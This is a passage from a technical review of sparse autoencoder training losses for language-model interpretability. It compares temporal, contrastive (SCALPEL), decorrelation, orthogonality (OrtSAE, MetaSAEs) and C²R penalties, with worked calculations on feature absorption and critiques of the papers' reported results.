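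The Temporal SAE showed no improvement on the absorption test. It had a mean absorption fraction of 0.24 and a split count of 2.19, compared with 0.22 and 1.96 for the Matryoshka SAE, all with large standard deviations. The paper says Temporal SAEs have fewer split features, but its figures show slightly more. The test uses first letters, which are properties of single tokens, so the calculation above predicts little effect. The paper doesn't include a test on topics that run through whole passages, which would be more informative.

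Persistence also differs from meaning. French, program code and legal boilerplate all persist, whereas a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts, some latents kept firing after their text had ended. They suggest that the model may retain the earlier context, but training neighbouring codes to agree could also produce this lag.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses Temporal SAEs to track reasoning features during reinforcement learning, because reasoning spans many tokens.

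### Learned timescales and video

The assumption that features persist has independent support. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that, in SAEs trained without any temporal loss, activations stayed aligned with a latent's direction for some time after it fired. The alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences of sentences taken from different documents, so the persistence depends partly on the document's continuity.

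Timescales varied widely between latents, and Luo and colleagues object to fixing a high-level group in advance. Their SAE gives each latent a state that combines its previous state, with weight λ, and its new activation, with weight 1 − λ. The decoder reads these states, and training sets a separate λ for each latent to reduce reconstruction error. Most latents learned short timescales and only a small fraction learned long ones, which suggests that reserving 20% of latents for the high-level group may be too many. A probe on the slowest latents predicted a text's subject nearly as well as a probe on latents selected using subject labels. Topic latents can therefore emerge without positives or negatives, although the states are less sparse than ordinary codes because they retain past activations.

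For video, *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) uses a contrastive loss with a temperature of 0.1. The positive is the patch at the same position in the next frame, and the negatives are all other patches in the batch. These include patches from the same clip, so two patches of one hand can be false negatives. If the hand moves, the positive may show something else.

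On DINOv2, an image model, an ordinary SAE reduced the average correlation between consecutive frames from 0.435 in the raw activations to 0.277. Adding the contrastive loss raised it to 0.299. A higher contrastive weight and nested groups of latents raised it to 0.462, but reconstruction got worse. The higher correlation did not make the latents more consistent in meaning. A score based on how similar a latent's top clips are fell from 0.365 to 0.327, or from 0.681 to 0.671 when similarity was measured with CLIP, an independent image-text model. The best contrastive latents classified actions 3.9 percentage points more accurately than the raw activations, but ordinary SAE latents also beat the raw activations, so the contrastive loss does not explain the whole gain.

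### Labelled targets as positives

Labels make it possible to choose much more narrowly which inputs may share latents. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) introduce SCALPEL in *Neuralyzing the Trace*. It is an SAE for unlearning, which means making a model stop giving certain information while preserving the rest. They use TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors, and divide these fictional authors at random into those to forget and those to retain. The two groups share a style, a vocabulary and a question format, so ordinary SAE training does little to separate them.

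For each author to forget, the researchers generate biographies, paraphrases and other rewritten texts with the facts unchanged. Any two tokens from texts about the same author form a positive pair. Negatives come from Wikipedia and texts about retained authors, but never from texts about other authors to forget, so the loss does not push the codes for different authors to forget apart.

SCALPEL multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction before computing cosine similarity. This norm-aware code reflects how much each latent adds to the reconstruction. Without it, the SAE could change similarities by doubling a latent's activation and halving its direction. With temperature τ, the loss for one token is

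−log [A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻)]

where A⁺ is the sum of exp(similarity/τ) over its positives and A⁻ is the same sum over its negatives. The full method also divides the latents into two blocks, an idea that comes from Yoann Poupart's 2024 work on chess-playing agents. A common block represents what the texts share, and a target-specific block carries the contrast between an author and the background.

The geometric argument for the loss is short. Because norm-aware codes are non-negative, every similarity lies between 0 and 1. With p positives and n negatives, the loss therefore cannot fall below

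log(1 + (n/p) exp(−1/τ))

A⁻/A⁺ reaches its lowest possible value only if every positive has a similarity of 1 and every negative has a similarity of 0. The tokens of one author then have the same code up to scale and share no active latents with the background. Zehavi and colleagues also prove that codes near this optimum nearly have these properties. If A⁻/A⁺ is within a factor of 1 + δ of this minimum, the average similarity to negatives is at most τδ.

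They stress that the result describes what the loss favours and does not prove that training reaches it. It assumes that a separated code can reconstruct about as well and as sparsely as any other. This is a strong assumption because tokens about one author differ, and a single code cannot reconstruct them all. The common block eases this conflict. The bound also applies only when the loss is extremely low. With τ = 0.1 and ten negatives per positive, the loss must be below 0.001 to guarantee an average similarity of at most 0.1 to the negatives.

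| Measure | SAE without contrast | Contrastive SAE, one block | SCALPEL, two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity within an author minus similarity to background, Qwen | −0.01 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Mean selectivity of the top five latents, Qwen | 1.9 | 4.0 | 24.5 |
| Best unlearning margin during tuning, Qwen | 0.073 | 0.528 | 0.526 |
| Best unlearning margin during tuning, Gemma | 0.313 | 0.518 | 0.517 |

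Selectivity is a latent's average activation on the target author divided by its average on the background. Both selectivity and the similarity gap are close to what the loss trains, although the researchers measured the gap on held-out activations. The unlearning margin is a more independent test. To compute it, they subtract the selected latents' contribution from the model's activations, then take the probability of correct answers on retained and held-out questions minus the probability of correct answers on questions to forget.

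Contrast improved this margin greatly on Qwen and moderately on Gemma. The two-block version was six times as selective but did not improve the margin further, so beyond some point selectivity may matter little here. These are the best values from tuning. In the main benchmark, which repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds, the SCALPEL variants lay on or near the best trade-off between forgetting and general ability. They were competitive with two methods that change the model's weights, although SCALPEL only filters activations and leaves the information in the weights.

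Several authors also ended up sharing latents as a side effect of the choice of negatives. The theory allows this for targets that never serve as each other's negatives. Sharing makes it easier to forget these authors all together, but removing one author's latents could affect another author.

### What each choice may suppress

SCALPEL's negatives can reward absorption. Consider a case where the parent feature is "novelist", the child is one particular novelist to forget, and all other inputs are background, with the frequencies of the running example. If both latents are in the contrasted block and τ is 0.1, the loss on the child's tokens is 0.19 for the correct code and below 0.001 for the absorbed one. The correct code has a higher loss because its novelist latent also fires on retained authors, all of whom are negatives. Subtracting the absorbed latent would remove part of the "novelist"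 direction along with the information about the person. Placing the parent latent in the common block avoids this, which is a good reason to have two blocks, but Zehavi and colleagues do not measure absorption.

| | Temporal SAE | SCALPEL |
|---|---|---|
| Source of positives | Neighbouring tokens | Texts about the same labelled target |
| Extra information needed | Order of the text | Labels, rewritten texts and a background set |
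| Latents it favours | Those that stay active through a passage | Those specific to one target |
| Latents it may suppress | High-level latents for brief events | Target-block latents for properties shared with the background |
| Remaining false negatives | Different texts with a common topic or language | Target and background texts with common facts or grammar |

A Temporal SAE is easier to train on general text because token order is always available, though it needs activations for two tokens per example. SCALPEL is better suited to cases where the target is already known. Its best single-block configuration for Qwen had only 1,024 latents, and the experiments cover one dataset and three small models, so they provide little evidence about general-purpose dictionaries.

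Other designs use chosen examples without treating the rest of the batch as negatives. Sparse shift autoencoders, which *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) includes in its comparison, train on pairs of inputs that differ in a few concepts, such as tense or sentiment. They encode the difference between the two activations and penalise using many latents to represent it. Shared features cancel out in the difference, so this penalty creates no false negatives, but someone has to supply the pairs. *AlignSAE* (2025) instead reserves six latents for six labelled relations and uses a classification loss to make the correct one most active. This fixes which latent represents each relation, but only for relations named before training.

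## Can latents be made independent of one another?

A contrastive loss requires someone to choose which inputs may share latents. An independence loss avoids that choice because it compares latents instead of inputs. The reasoning is that latents in a good dictionary should share little information, since shared information is redundant. Researchers have applied such penalties to either the latents' activations or their decoder directions. These two approaches can favour opposite codes, as the parent and child example showed earlier.

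### Independence, correlation and orthogonality

Two latents are independent if the activation of one gives no information about the activation of the other. They are uncorrelated if the average product of their activations equals the product of their average activations. Their decoder directions are orthogonal if their dot product is zero. Independence and correlation depend on the dataset, while orthogonality depends only on the SAE's weights.

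Independent latents are always uncorrelated. The other inferences that people are tempted to make all fail:

| False inference | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Uncorrelated latents are independent | Latent A has a strength of 0, 1 or 2, each on a third of inputs, and latent B fires at 1 exactly when A is at 1. Their correlation is zero, but A determines B. |
| Latents that are independent in pairs are independent as a group | Two latents each fire on a random half of inputs, and a third fires when exactly one of them does. Any two are independent, but together they determine the third. |
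| Latents with orthogonal directions are uncorrelated | In the correct code for the parent and child, the directions are orthogonal but the child latent fires only when the parent latent does. |
| Independent latents have orthogonal directions | Two features occur independently, but the model represents them in directions 60° apart. Accurate latents for them have a cosine of 0.5. |

In the correct code for the running example, the two latents fire together on 5% of inputs. If they were independent, they would fire together on 0.25 × 0.05 = 1.25%. Dividing the difference by the product of their standard deviations, 0.433 and 0.218, gives a correlation of 0.40. In the absorbed code the latents never fire together, and the same calculation gives a correlation of −0.11.

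| | Correct code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the activations | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| Squared correlation | 0.158 | 0.013 |
| Cosine of the decoder directions | 0 | 0.71 |
| Squared cosine | 0 | 0.50 |

A penalty on squared correlation is therefore twelve times as high for the correct code. For a child feature with frequency C that always occurs with its parent, the penalty favours absorption if the parent's frequency is below (1 + C)/2. In this example that threshold is just over half of all inputs, and few features are that common.

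The correlation between the parent and child latents is exactly zero in one partly absorbed code. The parent latent averages 0.20/0.95 = 0.21 on inputs without the child, so the two are uncorrelated if the parent latent also fires at 0.21 on inputs with the child. The child latent then carries the other 79% of the parent's direction. Reconstruction is still perfect, but the parent latent gives only a weak signal as a detector on inputs with the child.

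The cosine rises steadily as the child latent takes over more of the parent's direction, so a penalty on similar directions always favours the correct code here. But this advantage depends on the example's assumption that the true directions are orthogonal.

### Correlated features and too few active latents

Real features need not be independent. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", on which features such as "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun" might all be present. "Country" and "North America" will often occur together, while "French poetry" and "Harry Potter" rarely will. An SAE that recovered these features exactly would have correlated latents, and a decorrelation penalty would increase its loss.

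To study how correlation affects an ordinary SAE, the two researchers built artificial activations from five features with orthogonal directions in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature occurred on 40% of inputs, so an input had two features on average. One feature, f₀, was positively correlated with the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated.

A BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active latents per input recovered all five features. Its latents had orthogonal directions and correlated activations, just as the features did. A second SAE started from this correct solution but was allowed an average of only 1.8 active latents, and training moved it away from the solution. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of f₀, or a negative one when the correlations were made negative.

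A simplified calculation explains the signs. Suppose f₀ occurs on 40% of all inputs but on 60% of inputs with f₁. Suppose also that the latent for f₀ cannot fire, and that the decoder's constant term supplies 0.4 of f₀ on every input. On inputs with f₁, the reconstruction falls short by 0.2 of f₀ on average, so adding 0.2 of f₀ to the direction for f₁ reduces the squared error. If f₀ instead occurs on only 20% of inputs with f₁, the best adjustment is −0.2.

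The effect is stronger in a larger toy model with 50 features, an average of 11 of them present per input. With five active latents, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. Training on reconstruction therefore favours the wrong features when the limit on active latents is too low. With 18 active latents, training also mixed features, though many latents were still correct. Gradually lowering the limit from 20 to 11 during training produced the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong.

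Mixed latents share components, so their directions become more similar. In this toy model, the average absolute cosine between decoder directions was lowest at the correct limit of 11 active latents. For SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it was lowest near the limits at which small sets of latents best detected known concepts. The study's main diagnostic, which measures how strongly inputs project onto the decoder directions, suggested a limit of around 200 for these models, while many public SAEs use fewer than 100.

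These results support comparing latents' directions instead of their correlations, since the correct SAE had correlated activations but orthogonal directions. They also suggest that too low a limit on active latents can make directions similar, in which case raising the limit may work better than adding a penalty. However, the toy features were orthogonal by construction, so low similarity was bound to indicate success.

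### Decorrelating activations without a decoder

Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, tests a loss that acts directly on activations. The model is a single linear layer followed by ReLU, with no decoder and no reconstruction error. Oursland interprets each output d_a as a distance from a learned prototype, so lower values mean better matches. The loss is

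−log Σ exp(−d_a) − Σ log Var(d_a) + ‖Corr(d) − I‖²

The log-sum-exp term is low when at least one unit matches the input well. Its slope with respect to d_a is exp(−d_a)/Σ exp(−d_b). In a mixture model, which treats each input as coming from one of several components, this is the share of the input assigned to unit a, called the unit's responsibility. Gradient descent thus moves each unit towards an input in proportion to the unit's responsibility for that input.

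The variance term stops a unit from giving the same output on every input. The correlation term is the sum of squared correlations between different units, with each pair counted twice. VICReg, one of the dimension-contrastive image methods described earlier, also combines a variance term with a penalty on covariance between dimensions.

Oursland trained 64 units on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with different parts of the loss:

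| Terms in the loss | Dead units | Sum of squared correlations | Entropy of responsibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | 64 | – | 4.16 |
| Log-sum-exp and variance | 0 | 1,875 | 3.77 |
| All three | 0 | 29 | 3.85 |
| Variance and correlation | 0 | 28 | 1.99 |

With log-sum-exp alone, all units died. Their responsibilities were equal, so entropy was at its maximum of log 64 = 4.16. The variance term kept the units alive but left many of them nearly identical. Across the 4,032 off-diagonal entries of the correlation matrix, a sum of squared correlations of 1,875 corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.68, and a sum of 29 to 0.08. The correlation term removes duplicates, and works equally well without log-sum-exp.

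In a separate comparison, a linear classifier on the outputs reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for a standard SAE of the same width and about 92% for the raw pixels. An average of 17 units had non-zero outputs on each image, compared with 32 in the SAE. Oursland attributes this sparsity to specialisation. But a zero output indicates a strong match in this model, so a typical image would strongly match 47 of the 64 units, which doesn't look much like specialisation. Neither model was tuned, and the SAE had fewer units than input dimensions, unlike those used on language models.

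A lower loss did not mean better features either. At the same learning rate, the Adam optimiser reached a loss of −1,420 with 93.1% accuracy, while plain gradient descent reached −967 with 93.5%. Oursland leaves the reason open, but scale is a likely explanation. Multiplying every output by ten lowers the variance term by about 295, leaves the correlations unchanged, and adds little to the loss through the log-sum-exp term as long as some units are at zero. CSR's contrastive loss can fall for a similar reason, when training increases the magnitude of the codes instead of making them more distinct.

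Oursland did not test language-model activations, where correlations would be hard to estimate and a penalty on them would also be biased towards absorption. In an SAE with 65,536 latents and 100 active per input, an average latent fires about six times in a batch of 4,096. If two such latents fire together once by chance, their estimated correlation is about 0.16. Sampling noise could therefore be larger than the real correlations. Running averages over many batches would reduce the noise, but training would have to track more than two billion pairs.

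### Orthogonal directions: OrtSAE

Penalties on decoder directions avoid that noise because the directions do not vary from batch to batch. Demian Till's 2024 forum post, discussed earlier, proposed such a penalty for language-model SAEs. Commenters suggested penalising only each latent's closest neighbour and making the penalty rise faster at high similarities. They also considered comparing only latents that had fired, but noted that a rarely firing latent could keep a useful latent away from the correct direction if their directions were close and training did not update the rarely firing one.

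Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, developed a version that scales to large dictionaries. At each training step, they:

1. divide the latents at random into chunks of 8,192;
2. find the highest cosine between each latent's decoder direction and any other in its chunk;
3. square these values and average them over all latents;
4. multiply the average by 0.25 and add it to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE.

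Splitting 65,536 latents into eight chunks reduces the number of comparisons to an eighth. Because the chunk size is fixed, the computation grows in proportion to the number of latents instead of its square. Any two latents share a chunk in about one step in eight, so training on 500 million tokens in batches of 2,048 compares each pair roughly 30,000 times.

A squared-cosine penalty would leave some absorption in place when combined with L1. If the child latent in the running example takes over a small fraction δ of the parent's direction, the squared cosine is only about δ², while the L1 penalty falls in proportion to δ. The squared-cosine penalty is better suited to BatchTopK, where a small shift towards absorption does not free an active latent and so brings no immediate benefit.

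The penalty on a pair of directions also does not depend on how often the latents fire, whereas absorption reduces the number of active latents by one only when the child is present. The penalty should therefore be most effective against absorption by rare children, such as latents for single words.

OrtSAE compares each latent with the neighbour that has the highest cosine, so it doesn't penalise opposite directions. This allows the antipodal pairs that SAEs use for signed quantities, but it also does almost nothing to prevent the negative mixing in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model. If four latents each contain −0.2 of f₀, their cosine with the latent for f₀ is −0.20, which OrtSAE ignores, and their cosine with each other is only 0.04.

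### What OrtSAE changes

The most detailed results come from layer 20 of two models, with 70 active latents per token:

| Model and SAE | Variance explained | Mean highest cosine | Meta-SAE composition | Absorption rate | SCR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 | 0.322 |
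| Llama-3-8B, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
| Llama-3-8B, Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3-8B, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 | 0.151 |

The mean highest cosine is what the first section called composition. It would be about 0.09 for random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so OrtSAE's directions are nearly as dissimilar as random ones. Meta-SAE composition is a different measure, for which Korznikov and colleagues train a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions and record how much of their variance it explains with four active latents per direction. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether switching off a few latents can remove an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier meant to recognise professions.

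Both composition measures are close to what the penalty trains, since nearly orthogonal directions share few parts for a second SAE to find, so absorption and SCR are better evidence. Absorption was 57% lower than with BatchTopK on Gemma and 53% lower on Llama, with a loss of only 0.007 in variance explained. This agrees with the running example and is the clearest improvement in measured absorption from any loss discussed so far.

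The Matryoshka SAE did even better on both measures. On Gemma, it had less than a sixth of OrtSAE's absorption, although its directions were more similar to one another. Low similarity is therefore not a reliable substitute for measuring absorption. OrtSAE had better reconstruction than the Matryoshka SAE, explaining 0.025 more of the variance on Gemma and 0.04 more on Llama.

On layer 12 of Gemma, all three designs had about the same automated interpretability scores and about the same results on probes that use a few latents. OrtSAE had a larger share of unusual latents. About 9% of its latents had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with every BatchTopK latent, while 1.5% of BatchTopK latents were that dissimilar to every OrtSAE latent. This measure does not show whether the unusual latents are useful.

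Examples of individual latents look more like absorption in reverse. A BatchTopK latent for the token "Queen" was almost exactly a sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for the same token and one for royal titles in general. Another, for the token "jaw", was a sum of latents for that token, for the mouth and for the letters "aw". Korznikov and colleagues looked specifically for latents that decompose this way, so the examples don't show how common the effect is.

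The penalty adds little training time. Computing it at every fifth step with five times the weight gave similar results, and training took 11% longer than BatchTopK with eight chunks or 4% longer with 64. Matryoshka training took 15% longer, far less than the 50% given in the paper's review of related work. Using more, smaller chunks misses more of the close neighbours, and absorption on layer 12 rose from about 0.15 with four chunks to 0.20 with 64. These values are hard to reconcile with the main result for that layer, a reduction of 0.17 or 65%, which implies a rate of about 0.09 with eight chunks. The layer 20 results do not have this problem. OrtSAE has since become a baseline for newer methods, including C²R.

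### A second SAE as a critic

A pairwise penalty can miss a latent that combines many others. Suppose a latent's direction is an equal mixture of eight other latents' directions, which are orthogonal to one another. Its cosine with each of them is only 0.35, so the squared penalty for each pair is 0.125, although the eight directions together reconstruct it exactly.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, addresses this by training the second SAE at the same time as the main one. The idea comes from earlier work in which Bart Bussmann and colleagues trained a meta-SAE on the directions of a finished SAE and found, for example, that a latent for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "German" and "famous person". In Levinson's version, the main SAE incurs a penalty when the meta-SAE can easily reconstruct its directions. For latent a, with decoder direction d_a and reconstruction d̂_a, this penalty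 is

exp(−‖d_a − d̂_a‖²/σ²)

It equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction and falls as the error grows. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE, with the meta-SAE held fixed, and five steps for the meta-SAE. Each direction therefore moves away from its current reconstruction, and the meta-SAE then adapts. The main experiment used layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents in the main SAE and 1,800 in the meta-SAE.

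Levinson measures success by the average absolute value of φ over all pairs of latents. φ is the ordinary correlation coefficient for latents that are either on or off. The best of nine settings reduced this average by 7.5%, from 0.00227, but raised squared reconstruction error by 9.3%. An interpretability score, based on whether a language model can tell genuine examples of a latent's activity from altered ones, rose from 0.230 to 0.248. This gain is small, and only 51.6% of matched latents scored higher.

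The reduction in φ is weak evidence of better latents, because absorption also reduces φ. In the running example, the absolute value of φ is 0.40 for the correct code and 0.11 for the absorbed one. Levinson did not measure absorption. The penalty on directions should discourage it, but the average of φ cannot distinguish better latents from absorption.

The size of the reduction is also uncertain. Four separately trained ordinary SAEs had an average φ of 0.00215, with very little variation between them. If the figures are comparable, the best joint SAE is about 2% below that average, because the 7.5% reduction was measured against an unusually high baseline. Increasing the penalty's weight to 1 raised the average φ instead of lowering it further, although the paper describes the effect as growing steadily with the weight.

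Some examples are convincing. In Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary SAE had one latent for both edible and browser cookies, while the joint SAE separated them. The joint SAE also gained a latent for Adobe's Flash software that scored 0.725, compared with 0.602 for the original "flash" latent. Other examples look more like ordinary feature splitting. The ordinary latent for "too" scored 0.727, while its replacements for the senses "excessively" and "also" scored 0.681 and 0.174. The joint SAE also divided "let" among three latents for suggestions, transitions and permission, only one of which matched the original score. The Gemma SAEs used to compare settings had not finished training, and only one setting clearly improved interpretability.

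### Orthogonality and unique codes

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization*, make the stronger claim that an orthogonality penalty makes features identifiable. Their penalty is the sum of squared dot products between decoder directions, computed at each training step for 1,024 randomly chosen latents. Unlike OrtSAE's, it includes every pair in the sample and treats opposite directions as similar.

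The claim rests on a standard theorem from dictionary learning. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in a dictionary. If each input has at most K active latents and

K < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then no two different codes can give the same reconstruction. The proof is short. The difference between two such codes would involve at most 2K latents, and their directions would have to cancel exactly. But if every cosine among 2K unit vectors is at most μ and (2K − 1)μ is less than 1, the vectors are linearly independent, so no combination of them can cancel.

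The experiments use K = 20, so the theorem requires μ to be below 1/39, or 0.026. This is very hard to meet with 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions. A bound in Miller and colleagues' paper implies that μ cannot be less than about 0.020 for a dictionary of this size. Random directions would have a μ of around 0.13, because μ depends only on the closest of two billion pairs. At 0.13, the theorem guarantees unique codes only when at most four latents are active. Miller and colleagues do not report μ for their SAEs, but it is very probably too high for the guarantee to apply.

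Even if uniqueness held, it would apply only to the codes for a given dictionary, and the dictionary could still be wrong. In the running example, the directions p and c give a unique code for every input, but so do p and (p + c)/√2. Uniqueness therefore can't rule out absorption.

The practical argument for orthogonality is that intervening on one latent would not change the components along the others' directions. Increasing a latent by α changes the component along another latent's direction by α times the cosine between the two directions. Raising the child latent by 1 therefore raises the component along the parent's direction by 0.71 in the absorbed code, but does not change it in the correct code.

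To test this, Miller and colleagues fine-tuned a TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B on mathematical problems, inserted it permanently after layer 12, and fine-tuned the model around it with the decoder fixed. They found latents for 12 male first names and swapped them while the model solved 30 word problems, in 3,960 trials. The intended name appeared in 60.1% of answers without the penalty and 70.9% with the strongest penalty tested. The old name almost never remained, and mathematical accuracy did not change significantly.

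This supports the claim that orthogonal directions make interventions more precise, at least for names. However, removing near-duplicates of a name's latent could also make swaps more effective, and the experiment does not separate this effect from reduced interference. The penalty also increased the number of dead latents. At ten times the strongest weight in the swap test, the SAE used less than half as many latents as it did without the penalty. In a matching test of latents' descriptions, scores stayed at about 40%, compared with 20% for guessing.

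### Features whose true directions are similar

All of these penalties would cause errors if the model itself represented two features in similar directions. Suppose the directions for "queen" and "king" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the two features never occur together. An SAE could represent them with one latent each. It could also use three orthogonal latents, one for the part that the two directions share and one for each remainder. The three latents reconstruct both features perfectly, but two must be active per input instead of one.

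If the model has a general feature for royalty, then the two original latents had each absorbed it, and the three-latent code is better. If the model has only the two specific features, the shared latent is an artefact of the penalty. The activations for "queen" and "king" are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires other inputs or experiments on the model. In OrtSAE's "Queen" example, the general latent also fired on other royal titles, which is evidence that the model has a general royalty feature.

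Some features also have more than one dimension, such as the circular representations that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention but leave out of their study. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle each have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with their neighbours, so a penalty on cosine similarity would discourage giving each point its own latent. OrtSAE could represent the whole circle with four latents at right angles without incurring a penalty, but none of those latents would correspond to one of the seven points.

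Till's test for truly similar directions was whether the penalty made reconstruction much worse. OrtSAE does well by that standard, explaining only 0.007 less of the variance than BatchTopK in both models. But a small drop in explained variance does not prove that the true directions are nearly orthogonal, because an SAE with spare latents can compensate for the penalty, as the three-latent code shows. Korznikov and colleagues treat similar directions as redundant and do not discuss features that are truly aligned.

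Levinson suggests this possibility as the reason the heaviest penalty made both reconstruction and φ worse. If so, a moderate weight is a compromise between separating mixed latents and preserving real similarities, and the right balance may differ between features.

Miller and colleagues avoid the conflict by fine-tuning the model to fit the dictionary. Their latents therefore describe the fine-tuned model, which may represent things differently from the original. The approach also worked less well on general text. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, the model predicted text about as accurately as one without an SAE, but the text it generated was often factually wrong. Miller and colleagues suspect that general text involves more concepts than the SAE's 65,536 latents can cover.

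## Does it help to make each concept use one latent across inputs?

Cross-sample Consistency Regularization (C²R), which Jin and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, also compares activations across a batch, but its aim is almost the reverse of an overlap penalty's. It tries to gather all cases of a concept into one latent, while an overlap penalty rewards an SAE for spreading activity over more latents. Jin and colleagues say that both splitting and absorption arise because the usual loss doesn't require an SAE to use the same latent for the same concept on different inputs.

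### Norms over the batch

At each step, C²R goes through four operations:

1. For each latent a, find the latent a* whose decoder direction has the highest cosine with a's own.
2. Compute the L2 norm of each latent's activations over the batch, ‖u_a‖, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.
3. Add the norms of a and a*.
4. Multiply this sum by the squared cosine, or by zero if the cosine is negative, and average over all n latents.

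With ρ_a for the cosine, set to zero when negative, the loss is

(1/n) Σ ρ_a² (‖u_a‖ + ‖u_a*‖)

and training adds it to the ordinary SAE loss with a weight λ. The squared cosine acts as a gate, because it switches the penalty off for latents whose neighbours are perpendicular to them.

The norms supply the pressure to consolidate. For a latent that is either off or on at strength 1, the norm is the square root of the firing rate, times a constant that depends on the batch size. Leaving out that constant and the gate, the norm sum ranks codes very differently from plain overlap:

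| Code | Plain overlap | Sum of norms |
|---|---|---|
| One latent firing on 25% of inputs | 0.0625 | 0.50 |
| Five latents firing on 5% each, never together | 0.0125 | 1.12 |
| Two copies of the 25% latent at half strength | 0.031 | 0.50 |
| Code A: two latents on every input, two dead | 2 | 2 |
| Code B: four latents on half the inputs each | 1 | 2.83 |

Splitting a latent evenly into m parts divides the overlap by m and multiplies the norm sum by √m. The last two rows are the codes from the first section, and the norm sum is lower for the crowded one. C²R therefore does not reward dataset-level sparsity, and without a reconstruction term and a gate it would push an SAE towards a few latents that fire all the time.

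Jin and colleagues derive the effect from the Minkowski inequality, which for L2 norms means that the length of a sum of vectors never exceeds the sum of their lengths. The two are equal only if the vectors point the same way. The column of the 25% latent is the sum of the five narrow columns, which are perpendicular because no two of the latents fire together, so their lengths add up to more than the length of the single column. Two half-strength copies of a latent have parallel columns, so duplicating it leaves the norm sum at 0.50. The gate has to handle that case, and does so because two copies have a cosine of 1.

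One more activation at strength 1 adds about 1/(2‖u_a‖) to a latent's norm, so the penalty rises √5 (about 2.2) times as much for a latent that fires on 5% of inputs as for one that fires on 25%. A plain overlap penalty instead rises five times as much for the frequent latent as for the rare one. When two similar latents could both represent an input, C²R therefore tends to assign the input to the one that already fires more.

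The conference abstract by Jin and colleagues describes the method as penalising the co-activation of latents with similar directions, but the loss contains no product of two latents' activations. Two latents with given norms and directions incur the same penalty whether they always fire together or never do.

### The guarantee and the running example

The theoretical case for C²R concerns two latents, one for a general feature and one for something that sometimes accompanies it. Suppose the child latent takes over a fraction δ of the parent's direction on the inputs that contain both. Let A be the sum of the parent's squared strengths on inputs without the child, C the same sum on inputs with the child, and B the sum of the child's squared strengths. The sum of the two norms is then

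√(A + (1 − δ)²C) + √(B + δ²C)

This assumes that the parent and child keep a constant ratio of strengths when they occur together, because otherwise one merged direction could not reproduce them exactly. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption explicitly in its absorption model.

The norm sum rises with δ when

δ/√(B + δ²C) ≥ (1 − δ)/√(A + (1 − δ)²C)

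After squaring both sides and multiplying out, the terms with C cancel and leave δ²A ≥ (1 − δ)²B, so the condition is

δ ≥ 1/(√(A/B) + 1)

Equation 24, in the appendix of the C²R paper, has this form, but Equation 13, in the main text, mistakenly places the 1 under the square root, which gives 1/√(A/B + 1). The mistake does little harm because the threshold in Equation 13 is always higher than the correct one, so any pair of latents that passes it also passes the correct threshold.

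What the condition guarantees is another matter. Above the threshold, the norm sum pushes absorption down. Below it, the norm sum pushes absorption up. In the running example A is 0.20 and B and C are both 0.05, so the threshold is 1/3:

| | Correct code | One-third absorbed | Fully absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the parent latent | 0.500 | 0.471 | 0.447 |
| Norm of the child latent | 0.224 | 0.236 | 0.316 |
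| Sum of norms | 0.724 | 0.707 | 0.763 |
| Squared cosine of the directions | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sum of norms × squared cosine | 0 | 0.071 | 0.382 |

The norm sum is lower for the correct code than for full absorption, which is not true of L1 or any of the overlap penalties. In general, this holds whenever A exceeds B, which for features of equal strength means that the child occurs in less than half of the parent's cases. But the sum is lowest at one-third absorption. A little absorption always reduces it, because the parent latent's norm at first falls in proportion to δ while the child latent's norm grows only with δ².

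With the gate, the whole penalty is zero at the correct code, where the decoder directions are perpendicular, and it keeps rising up to full absorption. The gate therefore selects the correct code by comparing decoder directions, as OrtSAE does. Jin and colleagues credit only C²R with a theoretical guarantee against splitting and absorption, but in this two-latent model OrtSAE's penalty favours the correct code just as consistently. C²R also shares OrtSAE's weakness against L1, because its penalty grows only as δ² near the correct code.

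Jin and colleagues measured how often their condition holds in trained SAEs, using 4 million tokens. It held for 88.1% of 4,555 pairs of latents that showed absorption, and the remaining pairs had little absorption. The median value of A/B was about 82, which puts the correct threshold at 0.10. For a typical pair, the norms alone would therefore reduce absorption to about a tenth of the parent's direction, but no further. That is still a large improvement on full absorption, though "guarantee" is too strong a term.

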